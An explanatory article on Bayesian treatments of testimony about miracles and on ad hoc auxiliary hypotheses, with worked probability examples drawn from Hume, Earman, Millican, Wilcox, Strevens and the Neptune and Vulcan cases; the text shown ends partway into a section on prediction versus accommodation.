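# Ad hoc hypotheses and tailored alternatives in Bayesian arguments about testimony and miracles

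## How does Bayes' theorem weigh a report of an extraordinary event?

Bayesian arguments about miracles use the rules of probability to assess how much a report of an extraordinary event should change someone's mind about whether it happened. David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that such reports do not deserve belief. Richard Price arranged the posthumous publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1763 and soon cited it in an attack on Hume's argument. Philosophers of religion now often apply the same methods to the resurrection of Jesus.

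Much of the modern dispute concerns assumptions that people add to a hypothesis to make it fit the evidence. A sceptic can describe a fraud or delusion that would have produced exactly the existing reports, and a believer can attribute purposes to God that explain the miracle equally well. Philosophers call an assumption ad hoc when it is chosen to fit evidence that the main hypothesis did not predict. A tailored alternative is a rival hypothesis built to make all the evidence probable. Adding assumptions to a hypothesis lowers its prior probability, and calculating the effect begins with Bayes' theorem.

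### The theorem in odds form

Suppose a courier's website lists a parcel as delivered, and the customer wonders whether a neighbour took it in. Hypothesis H is that the neighbour did, and its negation, not-H, is that the neighbour did not. H and not-H form a partition, a set of hypotheses of which exactly one must be true. Not-H leaves open where the parcel is. A thief may have taken it, the courier may have left it in another street, or it may still be on the doorstep. Each of these is a subhypothesis of not-H, a more specific claim that entails it.

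The customer knows from past deliveries that the neighbour takes in about one parcel in five. So the prior probability of H, its probability before the evidence in question, is 20%, and the prior odds are 1 to 4. Now the customer opens the door and finds the step empty. The likelihood of this evidence E on a hypothesis is the probability of E supposing that hypothesis true, written P(E|H). If the neighbour took the parcel in, the step would certainly be empty, so P(E|H) is 1. If the neighbour did not, the parcel would probably still be there. Say the step would be empty one time in ten, so that P(E|not-H) is 0.1. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the Bayes factor, here 10. Bayes' theorem in odds form is then a single multiplication:

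posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

or, written out,

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 10 gives odds of 10 to 4. The posterior probability of H, which is its probability once the customer has taken the empty step into account, is therefore 10/14, or about 71%.

P(E|H) and P(H|E) are different quantities. The empty step was certain given the neighbour's help, but the neighbour's help is only 71% probable given the empty step. The word "prior" also needs some care, because a prior is prior only to the evidence under discussion and already reflects whatever the customer knew before opening the door. (The theorem's name is a courtesy. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, notes that neither Bayes's original essay nor Price's work contains it.)

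### One witness

Suppose the evidence is a witness's report that an event M took place, and the prior probability of M is one in a million. If M happened, the chance that the witness would report it is 99%. If M did not happen, the chance is 1 in 10,000. The Bayes factor is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, or 9,900, which is very strong evidence by everyday standards. But the prior odds were 1 to 999,999, and multiplying them by 9,900 brings them only to about 1 to 101. The posterior probability of M is about 1%.

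Counting cases makes the result less strange. In a billion occasions like this one, M happens on 1,000, and the witness reports it on 990 of them. M does not happen on the other 999,999,000, but the witness still reports it on about 100,000 of them. Someone who hears the report knows only that this is one of the roughly 101,000 occasions with a report, and M happened on 990 of those.

Changing one number at a time shows how much each of them matters.

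| Prior probability of M | Chance of the report if M happened | Chance of the report if M did not happen | Posterior probability of M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 49.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10% |
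| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 in 10,000,000 | 90.8% |

Raising the chance that the witness reports a real event from 99% to 100% barely increases the Bayes factor. The chance of a false report, however, can shrink by a factor of ten, a thousand or a million, and the Bayes factor grows by the same factor. This is why arguments over a particular miracle are so often about the prior and P(E|not-H). With a witness this likely to report a real event, the report makes M about as probable as not when the chance of a false report is about equal to the prior.

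### Which error rate belongs in the formula

The one-in-10,000 figure in the example is the chance that the witness would make this particular report if M had not happened. It is easy to confuse with the rate at which the witness gets things wrong, but the two can differ enormously.

Peter Millican (2024), in a draft of *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, illustrates this with a lottery. A local newspaper prints 718 as the winning number from a draw of 1,000 tickets. The clerk who takes the number down is right 99% of the time and otherwise writes one of the wrong numbers at random. For the report to be false, ticket 718 must lose (99.9%), the clerk must make an error (1%), and the clerk must write 718 out of the 999 wrong numbers (1 in 999). The probability of all three is 0.001%. The probability of a true report of 718 is 0.1% × 99%, or 0.099%, which is 99 times as great, so the holder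 of ticket 718 should be 99% confident of having won. A reader who only compared the clerk's 1% error rate with the ticket's one-in-1,000 prior would disbelieve the report, because the error rate is ten times the prior. But that rate includes every error the clerk could make, and few of them would produce 718.

Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, asks why a witness who says that John Doe won the lottery would name him in particular. If a mistaken witness is no more likely to name John Doe than anyone else, the general error rate is divided among all the names the witness could wrongly give, so the probability of wrongly naming him is very small.

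Sometimes a witness's errors favour one particular outcome. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through such cases in the early nineteenth century, and John Earman reworks them in modern notation in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). If the person announcing the lottery number has a side bet on ticket 79, a false announcement of 79 becomes more likely, and the posterior probability that 79 won can fall sharply. Laplace's second case is an urn with one white ball and many black ones. A witness who gets the colour wrong one time in ten reports that the ball drawn was white. With two balls in the urn, the report is 90% likely to be true. With 1,000, it is true only once in 112 times. The chance of mistakenly reporting white when the ball is black equals the witness's general error rate, because a person who misperceives a black ball can only call it white. Adding black balls therefore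 lowers the prior without making that mistake any rarer. In a lottery with no side bet, adding tickets lowers both the prior and the chance of a false report of any particular number, so the report stays credible.

### Hume's maxim

Hume proposed a test, though he had no formula of this kind. He says testimony can establish a miracle only if it is "of such a kind" that its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event it reports. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would compare the probability that the witness was deceiving or deceived with the probability that the event had really happened, and would "always reject the greater miracle". By "more miraculous" he means less probable, but it is much less clear which probabilities he wants compared, and Earman and Millican disagree about this.

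On Earman's reading, the simplest available, both probabilities should take the testimony into account because the listener already has it. The maxim then requires that M be more probable than not-M given the report, which means that M's posterior must be above one half. Earman concludes that the maxim is an "unhelpful tautology": testimony makes a miracle credible only if it makes the miracle more probable than not. Nobody in the eighteenth-century debate denied this, and Price and Hume's other critics thought they had evidence that met the condition.

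Earman had considered another reading, from the philosophers Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel, which compares the prior of M with the probability that M does not happen and the witness reports it anyway. He grants that the prior must be larger for the testimony to be credible, but this condition is not sufficient. If the prior is one in a million, the probability of a false report is 0.9 in a million, and the witness would report a real M only half the time, the condition is met but the posterior is only about 36%. Earman points out that Hume seems to offer his maxim as a sufficient condition as well as a necessary one.

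Earman also finds a cruder argument in the first part of Hume's essay. If uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of 1, then a breach of the law has a prior of zero, and no Bayes factor can raise it. Earman objects that physicists spend a good deal of money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever seen, and that this would be hard to understand if its probability were zero. His objection to the position is right, but it is doubtful that Hume held it. In *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013), Millican quotes a 1761 letter in which Hume says that proofs from experience come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker, a distinction he would not have needed if he thought the prior was zero.

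Millican's main defence of Hume's maxim rests on the words "of such a kind". He reads Hume as comparing two probabilities that can be assessed separately. One is the probability f that testimony of this general kind is false, whatever it reports, and the other is the probability m that the event occurs, whoever reports it. A true report of the event then has probability m(1 − f) and a false one has probability (1 − m)f, so the true report is more probable exactly when f is less than m. On this reading the maxim has content, and people do get it wrong. Millican's example is a genetic test that gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, for a condition that affects one person in a million. Most people who tested positive would fear the worst, but their chance of having the condition is only 1 in 1,002. Psychologists named this mistake the base rate fallacy in the twentieth century, and Millican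 credits Hume with seeing it first.

But the derivation assumes that f is the same whatever the testimony reports, and Millican himself shows that this assumption fails outside yes-or-no cases like the test. In April 1967 a BBC announcer reported that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if one such bulletin in 20 contained an error, a figure Millican calls very ungenerous, listeners were right to believe the report, although under the maxim they should have rejected it. As in the lottery case, a mistaken announcer would have been very unlikely to name Foinavon and describe that pile-up by chance.

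In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025), Millican revises the maxim to state that no testimony can establish an improbable event M unless a false report of M, given that M did not happen, would be less probable than M. The one-in-a-million example fails this test by a factor of 100. For events with a tiny prior probability, the revised maxim is almost the same as the condition Gillies and Sobel proposed. It also shares the limitation Earman noticed, since testimony can pass the test and still leave M improbable. Millican accepts this limitation and says the maxim is no "magic bullet". Applying it requires finding out how readily people produce false reports of that kind of event.

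Palonen tries to get that figure from the record of ordinary testimony. The calculation starts with almost no assumption about how rare the event is, but assumes that witnesses err less than 20% of the time. Given one report of the uncommon event among many reports of the common one, the probability that the odd report is true settles at about one half as the number of reports grows. Long agreement among witnesses is evidence that the event is rare, but also that witnesses are reliable, and the two effects roughly cancel. Adding three reports of the uncommon event that are known to be false still leaves the probability at about 0.2. These surprisingly high figures depend on Palonen's explicit assumption that a witness is as likely to mistake the common event for the uncommon one as the reverse. Hume denied this because he thought people enjoy wonders and like to pass them on, so their mistakes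 lean towards the marvellous. Millican gives the example of a foggy loch at twilight, where there is no reason to expect people to mistake logs for monsters exactly as often as the reverse.

Earman partly agrees with Hume. He considers a prior of one in 100 million and a devout witness who would almost surely report a miracle on seeing one. The testimony then succeeds only if the chance of a false report is below about one in 100 million, and a follower of Hume can reasonably doubt that any enthusiast meets that standard. But Earman denies that Bayes' theorem settles the matter. Two people can both obey the rules of probability and still start from different numbers, and for religious miracles there is too little undisputed data on how often witnesses are wrong to make them agree. The choice of comparison group also matters. Religious enthusiasts in general may have a poor record, but in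 his later book Earman imagines witnesses who think faith should not rest on miracles and who are determined to keep false ones out of the canon. He would expect their record to be much better.

Despite their heated exchange, the two agree on a good deal. Neither thinks a low prior is enough to dismiss a report, since a small enough chance of false testimony will overcome any prior above zero, and several independent witnesses can lower that chance. Both also reject Price's claim that an honest witness who is right nine times in ten makes whatever he reports 90% probable. The prior itself is open to dispute because, as Millican observes, a Christian can accept that the dead ordinarily stay dead and still deny that this fixes the probability of God raising one particular man.

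P(E|not-H) is harder to estimate because it depends on what might have happened instead of H, which not-H does not specify. Earman gives the case of a man who reportedly walks across a lake. If he did not, the lake may have been empty, or a man may have crossed it hanging from a balloon by wires too fine to see. Suppose a careful observer looking at an empty lake would report a man walking on it once in ten million times. With a prior of one in a million and a 99% chance of reporting a real miracle, the posterior is about 91%, as in the last row of the table. Now suppose that, if there was no miracle, there is a one in 100,000 chance that someone rigged up the balloon, and that an observer who saw the trick would be 99% likely to report a man walking on the lake. The chance of the report without a miracle rises to about one in 100,000, and the posterior falls to 9%. The witness is equally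 careful in both calculations, but the second includes another way the report could arise without a miracle.

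## When is an added assumption ad hoc, and what does it cost?

The balloon and its invisible wires are an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption that changes the probability of the evidence when added to a main hypothesis. The balloon makes the observer's report easier to explain, but a sceptic who proposes it must also defend it. Philosophers have argued for decades about which auxiliary hypotheses are ad hoc. How adding one affects the prior probability of the combined hypothesis is less controversial, because it follows from the rules of probability.

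### The likelihood-prior trade-off

In the missing parcel example, there was a 10% chance that the doorstep would be empty if the neighbour did not take the parcel in. Suppose this 10% consists of a 4% chance that a thief took the parcel and a 6% chance that the courier left it in another street. A customer who is convinced that the neighbour had nothing to do with it can blame a thief. A theft would certainly leave the step empty, so the likelihood rises from 10% to 100%. But the prior falls from 80% for "the neighbour did not take it" to 80% × 4%, or 3.2%, for "the neighbour did not take it and a thief did".

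The general rule for a main hypothesis H and an auxiliary A is

P(H and A) = P(H) × P(A|H)

H and A together are never more probable than H alone, because P(A|H) cannot exceed 1. They are less probable whenever P(H) is above 0 and P(A|H) is below 1. Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, calls this the likelihood-prior trade-off. He says specialists will find it obvious, but in his experience people sometimes reason as if adding an assumption doesn't lower a hypothesis's probability, so long as the assumption is possibly true.

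Once the customer has seen the empty step, the neighbour has a probability of 71%, the wrong street 17% and the thief 11%. The thief accounts for the empty step exactly as well as the neighbour does and is still about six times less probable. The neighbour's 71% is also what the original calculation gave, and that calculation never mentioned thieves. The two agree because the likelihood of E on a hypothesis is already an average over all the auxiliaries that might accompany it:

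P(E|H) = P(E|H and A) × P(A|H) + P(E|H and not-A) × P(not-A|H)

If H is the claim that the neighbour did not help, and A is the added assumption about the thief, then the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.06. Naming the thief draws attention to the first term but does not change the sum, which is still 0.1.

Mentioning an auxiliary hypothesis can still reveal that an earlier estimate was wrong. A customer who had forgotten about thieves would have put the chance of an empty step at 6%, and should raise it to 10% when someone mentions them. Mentioning the balloon had the same effect in the lake example, where the first estimate of the chance of a false report had left out trickery. The size of the correction depends on how probable the forgotten possibility was. Wilcox gives the example of someone who falls ill after taking a supposedly safe medicine and then remembers eating something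 they are allergic to. An allergic reaction was already likely, so it explains the symptoms and barely weakens the belief that the medicine is safe.

When a hypothesis needs several assumptions, their probabilities multiply. Wilcox considers four of the facts that Darwin cited against special creation, the view that God made each species separately. One is that some geese have webbed feet but seldom go near water. A defender of special creation can say of each fact that God simply wanted it so. If each of these wishes has a probability of 0.5 and none affects the others, the probability of all four is 0.0625. Wilcox gives the same facts a probability of 0.2 on natural selection. The figures are only illustrations, and multiplying the separate probabilities is valid only if the assumptions are independent given the main hypothesis. If the first assumption makes the second more likely, the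 second factor is P(A2|H and A1), which may be close to 1.

### Popper's test and independent support

Karl Popper did not want to judge theories by their probability, and he described ad hocness without referring to it. "Ad hoc explanations are explanations which are not independently testable," he wrote (quoted in Votsis 2016, *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*). On this view, an ad hoc assumption is flawed because it predicts nothing beyond the evidence it is supposed to explain.

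Votsis objects that anyone can pass the test by adding irrelevant material. Someone might explain lightning by saying that Zeus throws thunderbolts when angry, then add that falling objects near the earth accelerate at about 9.81 metres per second squared. The enlarged explanation has testable consequences that turn out to be true, but it explains lightning no better than before.

A case from physics caused Popper more difficulty. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether contract by just enough to hide the effect. Popper used the proposal as his example of an untestable rescue. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum replied in 1959 that it made a separate prediction, which the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment had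 shown to be false, and Popper conceded the point. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (2018) reports that physicists including Einstein still regarded the contraction as ad hoc. Lorentz himself admitted that it rested on an assumption about the forces between molecules which "there is no reason to make".

Many philosophers have since replaced independent testability with independent support, so that an assumption is ad hoc if the only evidence for it is the evidence it was introduced to explain. Schindler rejects this too. One of his examples is the "Gosse dodge", the reply that God placed fossils in the rocks, perhaps to test people's faith. If the reply covers all fossils, every new fossil agrees with it and so seems to give it independent support, yet it remains ad hoc. Schindler admits that a defender of independent support could demand a different kind of evidence,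 not just more fossils.

The Gosse dodge has a simpler answer in terms of probability. A new fossil is just as likely if the earth is ancient as if it is young and the fossils were planted, so finding one cannot favour the young earth. The same reasoning explains why independent evidence usually helps. Evidence that bears on A alone can raise P(A|H), and the higher P(A|H) is, the less adding A to H lowers the overall probability. Wilcox therefore thinks that independent justification matters only insofar as it affects the assumption's probability. An assumption can also be probable without any special search for evidence, as the allergy was.

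### Dividing the blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a prediction seldom follows from a theory alone. To predict the orbit of a planet from Newton's laws, an astronomer must also assume which other bodies are pulling on it. If the planet departs from the predicted orbit, the laws may be wrong or the list of bodies may be incomplete, and the astronomer cannot tell which by logic alone.

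In *Scientific Reasoning*, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach see nothing wrong in principle with an assumption introduced only to save a theory. They say people disbelieve some of these assumptions because the assumptions are utterly implausible. Michael Strevens thought this answer incomplete because it distinguishes assumptions that are credible after the evidence from those that are not, but doesn't explain why the main hypothesis loses credibility in some cases and almost none in others.

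In a 2001 paper Strevens proposed that the answer lies in the prior probabilities. He calls a new auxiliary ad hoc if someone picks it for its ability to rescue the main hypothesis, so for him the term carries no criticism. The rescue is "glorious" if the main hypothesis was much more probable than the old auxiliary, because the old auxiliary then takes most of the blame for the failed prediction. It is "desperate" if the old auxiliary was the more probable of the two. As Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, restates the result, when the evidence rules out H and A together and has no other effect,

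P(H|E) = P(H) × [1 − P(A|H)] / [1 − P(A|H) × P(H)]

Suppose H has a prior of 90%, the old auxiliary A has a prior of 60%, and the two are independent. After the failed prediction H falls to 78%, but A falls to 13%. If the two priors change places, H is the one that falls to 13%. A scientist who keeps a well-supported theory and gives up a shaky assumption may therefore be reasoning perfectly well, and Gershman uses the formula to argue that much apparent stubbornness in the face of contrary evidence can be rational. (A new auxiliary still has to be credible itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* notes that replacing A can lift the likelihood above zero while the evidence against the replacement keeps the posterior low.)

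The formula's weak point is its assumption that the evidence has no other effect. In a 2005 reply to Strevens, Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman argued that this idealisation is far stronger than it looks and oversimplifies the problem. For the formula to hold, E must be just as probable if H is false as it is if H is true and A is false. If E is instead ten times as probable when H is false, because H has rivals that predicted it, then with the original priors of 90% for H and 60% for A, the probability of H falls to 26% instead of 78%. The formula leaves out this effect because it contains no likelihood for the rivals.

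Gershman thinks exceptions to the condition are probably rare. In disputes about miracles they are normal, since each side proposes its hypothesis because it makes the evidence probable, and argues that the other side's hypothesis does not.

### Assumptions that the rival does not need

In *On Not Counting the Cost*, Lydia McGrew (2014) compares a hypothesis H with its rival, not-H, from the start. On her account, an ad hoc rescue lowers the probability of H because H needs an auxiliary that is improbable given H, while not-H doesn't need one.

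Wilcox illustrates this with a story the comedian Bill Hicks told about meeting a man who believed the world was 12,000 years old. When Hicks asked about dinosaur fossils, the man answered that God had put them there to test our faith. Wilcox supposes that, on a young earth, there is a 1% chance that God would do this, and that if God did, there would certainly be fossils. He puts the chance of finding dinosaur fossils on an ancient earth at 50%, without God needing to plant them. If nothing else would produce such fossils on a young earth, their probability is 0.01 if the earth is young and 0.5 if it is ancient. Someone who began with even odds should then give the young earth a probability of about 2%.

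But the man in the story may notice that planted fossils make the evidence certain and still treat a young earth as if it were as probable as before. If he starts from even odds and uses a likelihood of 1 for his own view, he arrives at 67% and so counts the fossils as evidence that the earth is young. McGrew calls this mistake "not counting the cost". She classes it as argumentative ad hocness, a fault in somebody's reasoning, and separates it from formal ad hocness, in which the hypothesis loses probability because it needs an improbable auxiliary. A person can defend a hypothesis with a formally ad hoc assumption without making a mistake, provided they admit that the hypothesis is now less probable.

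On Schindler's coherentist account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a reason to believe it. Lorentz's admission about the molecular forces fits this description well. So does the Higgs mechanism, which physicists use to explain why elementary particles have mass. Many of them called it ad hoc because of its arbitrary features, such as particle masses that have to be set from experimental results. Simon Friederich and colleagues argued in 2014 that the mechanism stopped being ad hoc when the discovery of the Higgs particle gave it independent support. Schindler replies that the discovery removed none of the arbitrary features, so the mechanism may well remain ad hoc until physicists find a better theory.

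In many cases McGrew and Schindler will agree, because a theory that gives good reason to believe A makes P(A|H) high. They can disagree when the support for A comes from outside the theory. The Higgs particle was no longer improbable after its discovery, so any fault Schindler still finds in the mechanism must be something other than improbability. That fault may be a good reason to look for a deeper theory, but it gives little reason to doubt that the particle exists.

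### Wilcox's test

Wilcox turns the idea of a costly auxiliary into an inequality. Let H1 be the hypothesis that someone wants to save, A the auxiliary, and H2 a rival that cannot be true if H1 is. Before the evidence, the odds of H1 against H2 are P(H1)/P(H2). Wilcox says that H1 with A accommodates the evidence at least as well as H2 does if H1 and A together do no worse against H2 after the evidence than H1 did alone beforehand:

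P(H1) / P(H2) ≤ P(H1 and A|E) / P(H2|E)

Bayes' theorem allows the right-hand side to be written out in full. P(E) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

P(H1) / P(H2) ≤ [P(E|H1 and A) × P(A|H1) × P(H1)] / [P(E|H2) × P(H2)]

Dividing both sides by P(H1)/P(H2) removes the priors of the two main hypotheses, and multiplying by P(E|H2) gives the test:

P(E|H2) ≤ P(E|H1 and A) × P(A|H1)

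So an auxiliary must make the evidence probable and must itself be probable enough given the hypothesis it is meant to save. In the fossil example, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1 × 0.01, so the auxiliary falls short by a factor of 50. Wilcox calls an auxiliary ad hoc when someone introduces it to save a hypothesis from contrary evidence and it fails this test against the hypothesis's negation. An auxiliary is more ad hoc the further it falls short.

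A creationist can reject the figure of 1%, and Wilcox accepts that his formula does not determine anyone's priors. But if the other numbers stay the same, the inequality requires the creationist to set P(A|H1) at 0.5 or higher. That means holding that someone who believed in a young earth, but had never heard of fossils, should have thought it at least as likely as not that God would fill the ground with the bones of animals that never lived. Wilcox suspects that even a creationist might have found this unlikely in advance, since one would hardly expect a loving God to mislead people so badly. Miracle hypotheses also raise questions about what God could be expected to do.

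The test implies, though Wilcox does not say so, that no auxiliary can rescue H1 if the evidence really favours H2. The right-hand side, P(E|H1 and A) × P(A|H1), is one of the terms that add up to P(E|H1), so it can never be larger than P(E|H1), which is smaller than P(E|H2) when the evidence favours H2. A rescue can succeed only if the evidence never counted against H1 and people thought it did because they had underestimated P(E|H1), as happened with the medicine and the allergy.

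Every auxiliary can fail the test even when the evidence favours the hypothesis. Suppose H1 comes with five possible auxiliaries, exactly one of which must be true, and each has a probability of 20% given H1. Each makes the evidence certain, while the rival gives it a probability of 0.5. Every auxiliary fails, since 0.2 is less than 0.5, but P(E|H1) is 1, so the evidence doubles the odds in favour of H1. Similarly, a defender of a miracle who shows that fraud, error and legend are each an improbable source of the reports has not shown that the reports are improbable if no miracle occurred. That probability is the sum over all such sources, including any that nobody has mentioned.

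### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers who tracked Uranus after its discovery in 1781 found that it strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted. In 1845 and 1846 Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated that the gravity of an unseen planet could explain the deviations, and observers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. In 1859 Le Verrier recognised that Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and he again proposed an unseen planet, which became known as Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity later accounted for Mercury's orbit without it.

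Popper's test does not separate Neptune from Vulcan very well. Both proposals were independently testable, because a planet should be visible through a telescope and should pull on its neighbours, but only Neptune passed the tests. If we require independent support instead, we classify both correctly after the searches, but Neptune would have been ad hoc until someone saw it. Schindler, following the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, objects that there is no evidence that astronomers at the time regarded the Neptune proposal as ad hoc or unsound.

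Wilcox constructs two sets of probabilities for the Neptune case. In both, Newtonian mechanics starts with a probability of 99%, and the anomaly in Uranus's orbit has a 50% chance if Newtonian mechanics is false. The sets differ mainly in how probable a planet like Neptune was before anyone knew of the anomaly.

| | Planet improbable beforehand | Planet probable beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the planet before the anomaly | 7.3% | 95.3% |
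| Chance of the anomaly if Newtonian mechanics is true | 9.1% | 98.0% |
| Newtonian mechanics after the anomaly | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Probability of the planet after the anomaly | 73.8% | 97.4% |
| Newtonian mechanics after the planet's discovery | 99.9% | 99.99% |

In the first column the anomaly is evidence against Newtonian mechanics, because the theory explains it only if the planet exists, which is improbable at this stage. The theory still remains probable because its prior probability was so high. The auxiliary fails Wilcox's test because P(A|H1) is about 0.07, below the rival's likelihood of 0.5, so Wilcox classes the planet as ad hoc at this stage. The planet's discovery then removes the difficulty. In the second column the planet was likely from the start, so the auxiliary easily passes the test, and the anomaly slightly raises the probability of Newtonian mechanics.

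The first column also shows why McGrew rejects the requirement that an ad hoc auxiliary, or the hypothesis it saves, must have a posterior of one half or less. After the anomaly, the probability that the planet exists is 74%, and the probability of Newtonian mechanics is 95%. Both are well above one half, but needing the auxiliary has still lowered the probability of Newtonian mechanics.

We need historical evidence to decide which column better describes 1845. Schindler's evidence suggests that 7% is too low, at least for the claim that another planet existed. Astronomers knew that Uranus had gone unnoticed until 1781, and they had no theoretical objection to another planet beyond it. But nobody had good grounds for 95%.

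Both sides of the inequality must refer to the same evidence in the same detail. Strevens observes that only a vanishingly small proportion of the possible arrangements of extra planets would have produced the deviations that astronomers measured. A planet with the right mass and orbit might have had a prior of one in 10,000. That is far below 0.5, Wilcox's figure for the chance that Uranus would stray in some way if Newton were wrong. But the chance that it would stray in precisely the measured way might be one in 100,000. The planet's prior is ten times that, so it passes the test. Wilcox makes the general point that an improbable auxiliary can succeed if the evidence is even less probable under the rival. A detailed sceptical story about a miracle report will always look improbable beside a vague rival that only has to explain why there was some report.

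When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, it was probably at least as plausible as Neptune had been, because the same method had just succeeded. Later evidence changed both sides of the inequality. Suppose, for illustration, that Vulcan had a 50% chance of existing given Newtonian mechanics, and that if it existed, astronomers had a 10% chance of failing to confirm it. Counting the failed searches as evidence lowers the Newtonian side from 0.5 to 0.05. General relativity makes both Mercury's orbit and the absence of a planet close to certain, so its side rises to nearly 1.

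Wilcox objects that Strevens's account depends only on prior probabilities and so does not obviously explain why Vulcan now seems ad hoc and Neptune does not. This objection is weaker than the one about the idealisation. Strevens's formula covers the point at which a prediction fails, and an astronomer can still apply Bayes' theorem again when telescopes find no planet.

### How much of the dispute is about the word

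Strevens counts the hypothesis that Neptune exists as a glorious ad hoc hypothesis. For Wilcox, it was ad hoc at first, if its prior was low enough, but not later. For Schindler, it was never ad hoc. All three could accept the same probabilities for the planet and for Newtonian mechanics at every date, and to that extent they disagree only about what to call "ad hoc". Wilcox says this about his own disagreement with Strevens, and he defends his usage by noting that Popper and many others also used the term as a criticism.

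Usage of "ad hoc" has never been uniform. Votsis quotes the historian Gerald Holton, who found that scientists called ad hoc hypotheses "reasonable", "natural" or "elegant" when they accepted them, and "artificial", "contrived" or "ugly" when they rejected them. Boudry (2013), in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day*, keeps the everyday derogatory meaning and stresses the context in which someone introduces the hypothesis. Christopher Hunt, in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2012), would give the term up. He concludes that it expresses individual scientists' aesthetic sense, and that it becomes meaningless if later data can retroactively cancel it. Wilcox persuasively answers the second complaint by pointing out that new evidence can make an improbable hypothesis probable, and nobody concludes that "improbable" is meaningless. Gershman treats "ad hoc" as only a label for hypotheses with a low prior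 and a high likelihood, so the assessment of a hypothesis depends only on those two quantities.

Some of the disagreement is about what makes a hypothesis faulty, not just about what to call ad hoc. Votsis calls a hypothesis monstrous to the extent that its parts are unconnected, like the limbs of Frankenstein's monster. One of his conditions for this is that the truth of one part does not make another part any more or less probable. That may be a fair complaint about a scientific theory, but it is separate from the question of how much an auxiliary assumption lowers a hypothesis's probability. The safety of the medicine and the allergic reaction to dinner may be unconnected, but adding the allergy lowers the probability only a little because the allergy is probable anyway. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, takes ad hocness to be a failure to meet the explanatory requirements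 of a theory. This also differs from improbability, since an assumption might be likely to be true and explain very little.

Strevens and Wilcox also differ over what has to go into the calculation. Strevens's result needs only the priors of the main hypothesis and its old auxiliary, at the price of assuming that the rival predicts the evidence no better. Wilcox's test needs the rival's likelihood. For the fossils this makes all the difference, and Strevens's formula does not apply to them. (Neither calculation includes the date on which anyone thought of the auxiliary, although some philosophers believe that this matters too.)

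Wilcox's verdicts depend on the choice of rival hypothesis. He treats an auxiliary as a failure in absolute terms only when H2 is the negation of H1, and in the fossil example he meets this condition by assuming that the earth is either 12,000 or 4.5 billion years old. With more than two possibilities, an auxiliary can pass against one rival but fail against the negation of H1. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.1 given H1 and its auxiliary, 0.05 given one rival, and 0.5 given a second rival with nine times the prior probability of the first. The auxiliary passes against the first rival because the evidence is twice as probable given H1 and the auxiliary. If these are the only rivals, the evidence has a probability of 0.455 given not-H1, which is more than four times its probability given H1 and the auxiliary, so the auxiliary fails against the negation.

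## Does it matter that an explanation was devised after the evidence?

Suppose a clinic scans a man's chest, sends a tissue sample to a laboratory and tells him that he has lung cancer. He goes to a healing service. A month later a hospital finds his lungs clear, and his family report a miracle. The laboratory's report is missing from his file. After hearing this, a sceptic suggests that the clinic mistook an infection for a tumour, and that the report would have revealed the mistake but was lost before the doctor read it.

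The family might object that the sceptic thought of this explanation only after learning the facts. They might also object that a misread scan followed by a lost report was improbable to begin with. People tend to confuse these objections, but only the second concerns a quantity in Bayes' theorem, the prior probability. The theorem has no term for when a hypothesis was devised, so the explanation has the same prior and the same likelihood whether a sceptic offers it before the hospital scan or afterwards. Yet most people would be more impressed by a sceptic who offered it before the scan.

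### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers say that a hypothesis accommodates evidence if someone designed it to fit that evidence, and predicts the evidence if it fits without having been designed to. Predictivism is the view that prediction confirms a hypothesis more strongly. (Older writers drew the line by date, as does Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, who asks whether evidence counts for less if people knew it when the theory was proposed.)

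According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes thought the advantage of prediction was imaginary. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis regardless of when it was proposed.

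Maher's best-known argument for predictivism involves a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both have made the same claim about the 100 tosses, but almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last one. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in 600 billion billion billion attempts, so even if reliable methods of prediction are extremely rare, it is far more likely that the second person has one than that they guessed, while the first person's list gives no evidence of any method.

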